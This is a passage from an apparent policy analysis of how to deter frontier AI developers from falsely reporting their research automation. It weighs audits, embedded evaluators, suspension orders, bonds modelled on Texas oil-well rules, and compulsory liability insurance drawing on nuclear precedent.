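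Anthropic cooperated with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which a developer that had falsified its figures might not do. The evaluators later acknowledged that their practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

Longer access may help outside assessors detect misreporting. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a developer that planned to lie could decline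 to make one.

A California bill, AB 1, would remove that choice. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, and strengthen protections for whistleblowers (Bauer-Kahan, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The evaluators would therefore have a clear reason to examine automation. Their constant presence would bring the chance of an audit close to 100%, and they would probably learn how staff label computing jobs.

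Congress could undo this, because the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law extend to outside audits and access to models. Other bills introduced in California on the same day would give developers more reason to lie. SB 27, as Mowshowitz describes it, would limit the share of compute that goes to AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If a developer's ability to continue its research depended on the figures it reported, the gain from misreporting (g) could grow faster than evaluators raised the probability of detection (p).

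### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can lose

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. An auditor that wants the company to renew its contract has a reason to accept a doubtful figure.

Suppose an auditor expects $30 million a year from a developer for five more years and would lose it all by exposing a false report. Staying silent is then worth $150 million to the auditor. If its silence would be discovered one time in ten, the auditor must stand to lose $1.5 billion to be deterred. A small auditor doesn't have that much money, so auditors can be judgment-proof too.

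METR avoided part of this problem by taking no payment from Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free use of the company's models for the work. The FRONTIER Act takes the more conventional approach of having the developer hire and pay the auditor for annual compliance audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but the auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

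ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. In the final phase of ARI's plan, the government would assign one of the two verifiers for each area of risk. Assignment is the most direct remedy because the developer can't replace a verifier that finds a problem.

The two proposals also differ on whether people harmed by a catastrophe should be able to sue the verifier. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, and nobody could sue it for property damage alone.

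ARI objects to immunity for what it calls "load-bearing" examiners, whose work the government relies on instead of doing its own examination of the developer. It would accept limited protection at first, while government examiners check the same things, but wants that protection to shrink as verifiers take over. It worries that a large industry of verifiers could be careless without having to pay for the results.

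There is a good case for giving verifiers some protection from liability, because no small evaluator could pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe, and many would refuse the work if one missed file could bankrupt them. But the FRONTIER Act protects negligent verifiers more than this requires. The main remaining sanction is losing their licence, which the government must revoke if models they approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A legislature could add liability for negligence up to, say, five years of fees. In the example, this would put $150 million at risk, which is too little to outweigh the lost contract when exposure is unlikely, so the government would also need to assign verifiers.

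### How a suspension can deter a firm that cannot pay

An order to suspend development can take away what the developer lied to keep. C's false report was worth $2 billion because it gave C more time for research, and C can lose that time even if it has no cash. The order would also probably survive bankruptcy.

A legislature could let the regulator suspend work once an audit showed that a figure was materially wrong, without proof that anyone had known. With the chances from the start of this section, C would face a 30% chance of suspension and a 15% chance of a fine. If a suspension costs C an amount S on top of its $5 billion of assets, the lie stops paying when

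0.15 × $5 billion + 0.30 × S ≥ $2 billion

S must be at least $4.2 billion. With permanent auditors, the two probabilities double and S can fall to about $830 million. If a six-month halt costs C $2 billion, a two-and-a-half-month halt would then be enough. This assumes C's owners still have something to lose after the fine, such as a lead over rivals that creditors could not seize.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

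The FRONTIER Act already contains a power to stop work, although its drafters did not design it to punish lies. The Secretary of Commerce could issue two kinds of order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

| Order | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | The Commerce Department, at a hearing; courts only on constitutional claims |
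| Final | A written finding with the facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable after a new finding | The federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court |

Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and a lawsuit doesn't automatically pause it. ARI would involve a judge much sooner, since the government would have to go to court within 72 hours and produce substantial evidence of severe harm.

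An order under the FRONTIER Act binds affiliates and successors, so Developer A could not escape it by moving the work to another subsidiary. The order also normally covers modified versions of the model. The $10 million daily fine for disobedience would deter little on its own, because B gains about $110 million a day if its $20 billion comes evenly over six months. The threat of prison would matter more, as would the court's duty to order compliance once the government showed a violation.

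A false report alone may not justify an emergency order. The order requires a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific conduct, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or evasion of human control. If B reports that AI does 10% of its research when the true share is 40%, it has misled the government, but the lie doesn't show that such a risk exists.

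The Secretary could argue that a developer that hides its automation is probably also hiding danger. That argument would be stronger if the concealed work had produced a model with alarming test results. Without such evidence, the Secretary would have difficulty showing that the danger is "imminent". California's AB 1 has a similar limitation, because Bauer-Kahan describes its emergency orders as a way to contain critical safety incidents or disclose information about them.

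Congress could create a separate, narrower power for false reports. The FRONTIER Act already bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration statement. A reporting law could similarly allow automated research only if the developer files an accurate automation report. If an audit found the report materially wrong, the developer would have to stop the affected research until an examiner confirmed a corrected figure.

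### The cost of stopping the wrong firm

A government can refund a mistaken fine with interest, but it can't give back the time a company loses to its competitors during a mistaken suspension. If 5% of honest reports led to a mistaken six-month suspension, and each suspension cost B $20 billion, honest reporting would cost B an average of $1 billion per filing. Customers could also lose a service they depend on, and researchers might be unable to use the model for safety work. Officials could abuse the power to suspend work. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria.

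Waiting for certainty also risks a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a false report added $50 billion to the expected harm from one. If a six-month halt costs $20 billion and would remove that danger, it is worth ordering when the regulator is at least 40% sure the danger is real. A 45-day halt costs B about $5 billion, so a 10% chance would justify it if 45 days were long enough to find and fix the problem. These thresholds may be too high, because rivals would pick up some of the business B lost.

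The figures support a short initial halt that can be extended only on stronger evidence, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act's two orders work. The Act also allows orders that restrict only particular uses, so a regulator could stop autonomous experiments while letting the developer keep serving its customers.

### Leniency for developers that correct their reports

Without ARI's protection for good-faith corrections, an engineer who discovered a month of mislabelled computing jobs would give the regulator evidence for a fine or a suspension, so managers might prefer not to look for such errors. A power to suspend work over wrong figures therefore needs an exception for figures that the developer corrects before an audit begins. The regulator then learns the true figures sooner and can spend its examiners' time elsewhere.

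Leniency for deliberate lies is harder to design. Suppose again that the detection probability is 20% and the required fine is $100 billion, and that B is three months into a six-month lie that has gained it $10 billion so far. If B keeps quiet, it expects to gain another $10 billion but faces an expected fine of $20 billion, so it will confess only if the reduced fine is below $10 billion. A fine that low would let B keep part of what it has already gained.

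A maximum fine of $150 billion would solve this problem by raising the expected fine for silence to $30 billion. B would confess in exchange for any reduced fine between $10 billion and $20 billion, and the lie would still be unprofitable. But C can't pay more than $5 billion, so its expected fine is $1 billion, the same as its gain from another three months of silence. Even a full pardon would give C no reason to confess unless the detection probability rose or C also faced a suspension.

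The offer should expire before the regulator announces an audit. Otherwise a developer could lie every quarter and confess only once an audit was announced.

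## Requiring developers to post bonds

Developer C may have too little to lose even under a better audit system. At a detection probability of 20%, its assets cover only half of the fine needed to deter it. A regulator could try to close this gap by requiring a *bond*, which is money or a guarantee that a company lodges in advance and forfeits if it breaks an obligation. US oil companies, building contractors and landfill owners already post bonds. (A catastrophe bond, despite its name, is a form of insurance, which the next section covers.)

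A developer forfeits a bond against false reporting if an audit proves that it lied. The regulator can therefore set the size of the bond, like a fine, by what the developer would gain from lying. A bond against harm would instead pay for damage after a disaster, and no developer could post one large enough to cover the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

### Setting the terms

The bond has to cover the difference between the required fine and what the regulator could collect anyway:

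bond ≥ g/p − W

For C, this is $10 billion − $5 billion = $5 billion. The regulator can only estimate the gain, g, so it also has to choose a safety margin. The US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) similarly has to estimate the cost of removing old oil platforms. Its rules use an estimate with a 70% chance of covering the full cost, but its *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) proposed using one with a 50% chance. An AI regulator that used a 50% estimate for g would set the bond too low about half the time.

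A developer could post the bond as cash, a *letter of credit*, or a *surety bond*. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the regulator on demand. Under a surety bond, another company, the *surety*, promises to pay if the developer defaults and may then recover the money from the developer. Texas accepts all three from oil and gas companies. The Railroad Commission of Texas's *P-5 Financial Assurance Instructions* require surety bonds and letters of credit to be on forms the commission has approved, which prevents a surety from adding exceptions.

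Cash is the simplest form of bond, but a bankruptcy trustee might try to cancel the deposit as a lien that secures a fine. A letter of credit is probably safer, because courts have generally held that the bank pays with its own money, not the bankrupt company's.

The law also has to define what forfeits the bond. Knowingly filing a false report or failing to keep the required logs should forfeit it, but an honest error that the developer corrects should not. The regulator could take five times the estimated gain, up to the full bond, so that a small lie isn't punished as heavily as a large one.

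A regulator that keeps forfeited bonds has a financial incentive to find violations. An independent administrative judge could decide each case instead, and the forfeited money could go to the general treasury.

Finally, if an audit and a ruling can take three years, the regulator should hold the bond for at least three years after the report, and longer if an investigation is still open. For a developer that files every quarter, the bond would then cover twelve reports at any time, so its amount should reflect what the developer could gain by misreporting in all of them.

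### Whose money is at stake

Suppose C posts a $5 billion bond. Its effect on C depends on where the money comes from.

| Source of the bond | Most the regulator can collect | Most C's shareholders can lose | Their expected loss from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's own assets | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| A loan | $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| A surety that takes no collateral | $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
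| New shares | $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The lie gains C $2 billion, so only the new shares make it unprofitable.

A bond posted from C's own assets keeps those assets available to pay a penalty, though it does not add to them. In the earlier example, C borrowed $4 billion and paid it out to shareholders, which cut its expected loss from a lie to $200 million. If C had already deposited $3 billion with the regulator, it could have paid out at most the remaining $2 billion, and its expected loss would have been at least $600 million.

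Borrowing the money for the bond doesn't help, because the lenders gain a claim on C's other assets. If C forfeits the bond, the lenders take C's remaining assets before the regulator can collect any further fine, and the shareholders still lose only $5 billion.

A surety bond doubles what the public can collect, but the extra $5 billion comes from the surety, which cannot recover money that C doesn't have. The surety can still influence C, because sureties can monitor their clients, demand collateral (sometimes from outside the business) and charge risky clients more (Boomhower 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*). Texas oil and gas producers typically paid 1–2.5% of the bond's value each year, but financially weak producers and those with poor safety records could pay more than 10–15%. A $5 billion bond would cost $100 million a year at 2% and $750 million at 15%.

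The premium discourages lying only if it depends on whether C lies. If the surety charges every developer the same rate, C pays that rate whether or not it lies. If the surety could tell that C was going to lie, it would charge C an extra $1 billion to cover its own expected loss (20% of $5 billion). Added to the $1 billion that C already expects to lose, this would cancel out C's gain from lying. Real sureties would fall between these two cases, and might, for example, offer a lower rate to a developer with reliable logs and frequent outside checks.

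Issuing new shares works because it puts the new investors' money at stake too. C now has $10 billion to lose, so lying costs it $2 billion on average. The investors would also have reason to question C's figures before it files them.

If developer A does its research through a subsidiary that could pay only half of the required fine, the best option may be a guarantee from the parent company. The guarantee would make the whole $100 billion fine collectable without requiring any cash to be set aside.

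### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studied a bonding rule for oil and gas producers there. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. A small company could avoid this cost by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an *orphan well*. Fines were often useless against such companies. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it had imposed for oil and gas violations, usually because the company had closed and had no assets.

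Texas began requiring bonds in 1991, but producers with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all producers. They had to post either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond covering all their wells, which was $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11–99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. About 97% of producers with bonds got them through a surety or a bank rather than depositing their own cash.

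Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, which had nothing to do with its safety or finances. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of similar companies that didn't need them yet. He also compared how often companies left the industry just before and just after the rule took effect. The table gives the main results from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

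| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in a year | Up 5–7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among companies that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% relative to Louisiana |

Small companies accounted for most of the exits. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in both years. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. In the 2015 version of the study, the companies that left had 42% more violations per well than those that stayed.

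The rule also seems to have made the remaining companies more careful. In the 2015 version, violations fell by 16% among companies that stayed in business throughout, compared with 19% for the industry as a whole. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers' violations fell noticeably after the law passed, while large drillers' barely changed. Shavell's model predicts this, because large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused.

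The evidence is stronger for exits than for pollution, because the staggered deadlines help identify only the effect on exits. Blowouts fell sharply in mid-2001, about nine months before any company had to comply. Boomhower suggests that companies improved their safety early to get cheaper bonds, but something else may have contributed. He found that Texas's other rule changes at the time were mostly procedural, and the comparison with Louisiana makes a national cause less likely.

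Bonds might work less well for AI developers than for oil and gas producers. Texas had more than 5,000 producers, so sureties could learn from many companies' accident records, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. An inspector can also see whether a well has been plugged, while a false automation figure may never be discovered. A bond increases how much a developer can lose by lying, but it doesn't make the lie more likely to be detected.

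### Offshore bonds that were too small

Offshore oil companies must plug wells and remove platforms that have reached the end of their useful lives. In June 2023, the estimated cost of doing this for everything left in US federal waters was $40–70 billion. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Interior Needs to Improve Decommissioning Enforcement and Mitigate Related Risks* (2024), the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds to cover this cost, less than 9% of the lower estimate.

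BOEM could waive these bonds if at least one of the companies responsible for a lease passed a test of financial strength. But a company that is strong when the regulator tests it may be bankrupt by the time the work is due. Between 2009 and January 2024, 37 offshore operators filed for bankruptcy. One of the largest, Fieldwood Energy, filed in 2018 and again in 2020, and left some wells that the public may have to pay to plug.

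BOEM spent years trying to tighten rules that had hardly changed since 1997. In April 2024 it finished a rule that it expected to require another $6.9 billion of security. In March 2026, under a new administration, it proposed reducing the requirement by about $6.2 billion. Companies with a credit rating of BB−, which is below investment grade, would no longer need supplemental bonds, and BOEM would again count the financial strength of a lease's previous owners.

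The shortfall overstates what taxpayers are likely to pay, because previous owners remain liable for the wells and platforms they installed or took over. Oil producers make this point in IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026). They also argue that the big companies that sold these assets often chose a higher price over security from the buyer, and that the 2024 rule changed those deals in the sellers' favour. An AI developer that files a false report usually has no previous owner to share the bill, so waivers like BOEM's would be riskier for AI.

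Companies can also sell a liability to someone who is less able to pay for it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue onshore oil and gas wells in four states were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a non-producing well was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years after a sale than one that had not been sold. Small buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but they can also go bankrupt and leave the wells unplugged. A developer could similarly move its automated research to a company with few assets. An AI law could prevent this by requiring the new owner to post a bond before the transfer.

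### Costs, disputes and a growing risk

Industry's main complaint about bonds is that they tie up capital. Talos Energy, an offshore producer, told BOEM that the agency's 2023 proposal would leave small businesses much less money to run their leases, and Beacon Offshore Energy expected oil and gas production to fall. In Boomhower's model, the yearly cost of collateral is the amount deposited multiplied by the difference between what the company's capital could earn elsewhere and what the deposit earns. If C's investors expect 15% a year and the deposit earns 4%, the bond costs C 11% of the deposit each year. The table shows how C's costs depend on the detection probability.

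| Detection probability | Required fine | New capital C needs | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $13.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $920 million |
| 20% | $10 billion | $5 billion | $550 million |
| 30% | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $180 million |
| 40% | $5 billion | none | none |

Better audits are therefore a good way to make bonds cheaper. Raising the detection probability from 20% to 30% would save C about $370 million a year, enough to pay for many examiners.

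B doesn't need a bond now, because it could pay the required fine five times over. Depositing $100 billion would cost it $11 billion a year for little benefit. The regulator could exempt B as long as its accounts show, say, $200 billion of collectable assets. The regulator would have to check the accounts often, because a developer whose value is falling fast may be unable to raise the money for a bond by the time it loses the exemption.

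Bonds can also drive small companies out of business, as they did in Texas. This was partly desirable, since the companies that left tended to have worse records. But Boomhower notes that the costs of underwriting and collateral can also exclude companies whose work would benefit society. Barring every developer whose assets fall below a minimum, an approach Shavell studied in 2005, could have the same drawback. To reduce this problem, the regulator could let C choose between posting a bond and accepting resident examiners. If the examiners raised the detection probability to 40%, C would not need a bond.

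C might not find a surety willing to back $5 billion, which is more than all the supplemental bonds BOEM held in June 2023. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025), a surety expert testifying for the oil industry questioned whether the market could supply even the larger well bonds New Mexico was considering. A developer that can't find a surety could still sell shares or accept more audits.

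Developers will probably contest any forfeiture, since it is difficult to prove what managers knew. A bond makes the delay less harmful, because the money is still there if the developer goes bankrupt during the appeal. Delay is more serious when a company disputes the bond itself. Before 2024, BOEM could not collect the security it had demanded during a company's appeal, which could take several years, and it had nothing to draw on if the company went bankrupt in the meantime. The 2024 rule requires a company that wants to delay posting the security while it appeals to post an *appeal bond* for the full amount, though BOEM's 2026 proposal would drop this requirement. An AI law should include such a requirement, or bar the developer from the research in question until it has posted the bond.

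Bond amounts also tend to fall behind the costs they are supposed to cover. The old minimum bonds for drilling on federal land dated from the 1950s and 1960s and had not been adjusted for inflation (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, 2025). The Biden administration raised the requirement, but in June 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would roll back the increase (Stevenson, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*, 2026). *Managing Environmental Liability*, by Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues, found that state bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. In Texas, a company with 100 wells posts about $2,500 per well, but plugging and cleaning up an abandoned one typically costs $20,000–40,000 (Texas Observer, *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*).

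A fixed amount could become outdated much faster in AI, given how quickly Anthropic automated its research in 2026. The bond would also grow proportionally faster than C's gain, because it covers only the part of the fine that C's own assets don't. If the gain doubled to $4 billion, the required fine would double to $20 billion, but the bond would triple from $5 billion to $15 billion. The law should set a formula for the bond, and the regulator should recalculate the amount with each quarterly filing. If C couldn't raise the extra money, it would have to accept more audits or pause the research.

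### Bonds in AI laws and bills

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not require developers to post bonds against false reports. The summary of the federal FRONTIER Act in *Congress moves at tech pace* does not mention a bond either. A less prominent bill from 2025 or 2026 may require one. Such a requirement could be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers proposals up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

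A bond requirement could be a useful addition to the FRONTIER Act for developers like C. The Act would require annual independent audits of companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Only companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, of which there are roughly five, would also have to hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments. C would probably fall below the higher threshold, so it would face fewer checks even though fines deter it least.

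## Requiring insurance and sharing losses beyond a developer's means

A bond is too small to pay for a catastrophe, but insurance can spread a large loss over many payers. Governments already require drivers to carry *liability insurance*, which compensates people the policyholder has harmed, and could require AI developers to carry it too.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that excludes anyone whose assets fall below a minimum. In one example, an activity has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. People who would gain 15 from the activity should go ahead, and people who would gain only 5 should not. But those who would gain 5 and own just 30 expect to pay only 3 in damages, so they go ahead anyway. Requiring participants to own at least 50 stops them, but it also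 shuts out people with less than 50 who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 works better here. The premium of 10 deters anyone who would gain only 5, while people who would gain 15 need to own only 10 to take part. Similarly, developer C would fail a $10 billion asset test however valuable its research was, but it might be able to afford a premium.

Whether required insurance makes a firm more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's care. In the earlier example of a $100 million accident, the best level of spending on care was $3 million, but the firm with $10 million spent nothing. Suppose the law makes that firm buy full cover. An insurer that can observe care charges $10 million if the firm spends nothing and $3 million if it spends $3 million, so care reduces the firm's total cost from $10 million to $6 million. If the insurer can't observe care,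 the premium is the same either way and the firm still spends nothing. Full cover would then make the firm with $100 million careless too, although it took proper care without insurance. This loss of caution is called *moral hazard*.

Many existing rules let a rich firm rely on its own assets instead of a policy, which avoids the problem for that firm. For poorer firms, Shavell argues that buying insurance can itself reduce care. Someone with $200,000 who might have to pay $1 million would lose everything after an accident, even with a $500,000 policy. If the policy costs $30,000, that person has only $170,000 left to lose and so takes less care. When insurers can't observe care, requiring minimum assets rather than insurance may therefore be better, even though it excludes some useful firms.

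### The insurer needs true figures

For an AI developer, "observing care" would include knowing how much of its research is done by AI systems and how well people supervise them. Suppose again that hiding its automation lets C continue work that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If C had a $20 billion policy, an insurer that knew about the added risk would charge it another $200 million. If C sent the insurer the same false figure it sends the regulator, its gain from lying would rise from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, and the required fine from $10 billion to $11 billion.

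The insurer's own checks could make up for this by raising the detection probability from 20% to 22%. That seems achievable if the insurer sends engineers to read the logs, but much less likely if it relies on annual questionnaires, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing with audits and repeated technical tests. The insurer would also have to tell the regulator what it found. Otherwise it might raise C's premium and keep the reason confidential.

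Insurance is a poor way to pay the fine itself. If C could insure a $10 billion fine for a flat premium, the regulator could collect all of it, but C would lose no more by lying than by reporting truthfully. Shavell notes that firms cannot buy liability insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. Insurers have also long excluded intentional acts, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies that exclusion to companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The exclusion would probably also apply to a developer that knowingly understates its automation. The insurance discussed here therefore covers harm, not fines.

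### When a lie voids the policy

An insurer can often cancel a policy or refuse a claim if the customer lied about something important. This looks like a useful extra penalty for false reports. The table shows how this penalty would affect C, which has $5 billion of assets and a $20 billion policy, after a moderate accident and after the $5 trillion catastrophe.

| Harm | C's loss if the policy stands | C's loss if the policy is void | Victims receive if it stands | Victims receive if it is void |
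|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Nothing | $5 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |

Losing the policy hurts C only after the smaller accident. The catastrophe ruins C with or without the policy, so its victims bear the whole cost of the lost coverage.

A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and let it seek repayment from the developer. Some countries' compulsory car insurance works this way. The insurer would bear any losses from the lie that it couldn't recover, so it would have reason to check the developer's figures before selling the policy. Premiums would rise for honest developers too, since the insurer would expect to miss some lies.

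### When insurers make their customers safer

Besides setting prices, insurers inspect factories, pay for safety research and refuse to cover firms that ignore their advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though the article discusses at length cases in which insurers failed.

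Insurers are best at preventing losses, on this account, when a few customers hold large policies against rare disasters. A policy for more than about $100 million gets individual attention, and an insurer that could lose billions can't wait for claims before assessing the risk. Specialist insurers tend to do better than general ones. *Mutuals*, which their customers own, do best of all, because customers benefit directly when losses fall. Strong competition can weaken prevention, since a rival can offer a lower price to a customer that another insurer has made safer. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, while its effect on small, frequent pollution was weak or harmful.

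The form of liability matters too, because an insurer can cut its costs either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Research that Trout cites found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer to keep fewer records of what its agents do, though an examiner needs those records. Trout recommends strict liability, which reduces the benefit of hiding carelessness. ARI's penalty for missing logs would also help.

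Trout also tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors, who might not have wanted to provide it after a disaster.

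Trout concluded that limited assets were not the industry's main problem, which contradicted the 2024 papers described below. He gave more weight to the race for customers, safety research that rivals can copy, and overconfident founders. He also described a *winner's curse*, in which the developer that moves fastest probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer risking its own money might be less optimistic.

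The conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which is the limit of what insurers can cover. A catastrophe could do far more harm. B could pay $20 billion with 4% of its assets, but if the harm were $5 trillion, it could pay only a tenth. Trout supports the point partly with an intuition that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Companies in Texas and the subsidiaries that *Bestfoods* protected did behave differently depending on how much their owners had to lose, though few of those companies resembled OpenAI.

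### How much cover developers can buy

Policies written specifically for AI currently pay up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. Most AI risk is instead in older policies that don't mention AI, which is known as *silent coverage*. In March 2026, silent coverage accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

Since January 2026, a standard form has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and companies including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own exclusions. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise in different risks. Munich Re, for example, emphasises models whose performance deteriorates, while Armilla emphasises false output. The study relied on public materials, so it describes what insurers advertise rather than what they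 would pay.

Developers seem to have little insurance relative to their risks. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put it much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.006% of the $5 trillion catastrophe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that Anthropic was using its own money to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement. Catastrophes may not be covered at all, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

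Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate a premium, and data from last year's models may be of little use in judging this year's. Trout found that insurers have priced rare risks fairly well once they knew what to look for, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism before 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Honest automation reports could alert insurers to a danger before it causes a loss. If insurers can't judge a developer's safety, they may set premiums by its size alone. That would still discourage some risky activity, but developers would get no discount for reporting honestly.

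Correlated losses are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50 million, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $500 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $1 billion. If every customer uses the same AI model and one fault would trigger all the claims, the insurer still expects to pay $500 million a year on average, but it has a 1% chance of owing $50 billion. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so this insurer would need $50 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

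Trout's 2025 article proposes a narrow mandate to create the missing market. The few leading developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer with a high credit rating. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because developer A would then be insuring itself and no outsider would look at its figures. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or 4% of C's assets. Most insurers would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't.

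### How the United States insures nuclear power

American nuclear power offers a precedent for handling losses larger than one insurer can cover. In the 1950s, electric utilities would not invest in reactors without protection from enormous claims, and insurers would not cover the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

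The money comes in layers:

- **Primary cover.** Since January 2024, the operator of each large reactor site has had to carry $500 million of liability insurance.
- **Retrospective premiums.** If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs. No owner pays more than about $25 million a year per reactor, so full payment takes over six years.
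- **Above the cap.** With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims for anything more, but it has not set the money aside.

Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which matches the lower premium in force until 2023. No accident has reached that layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the system has handled a moderate accident well but is untested on a huge one.

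Nuclear operators had been liable for each other's losses since 1975, but they created a strong self-regulatory body and a mutual insurer only after they had seen a serious accident, at Three Mile Island, and had to pay premiums in advance. The self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects plants, and the mutual insurer uses the results to set premiums. INPO once got a company's chief executive removed by showing its ignored warnings to the board and the federal regulator.

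### The case for copying nuclear liability

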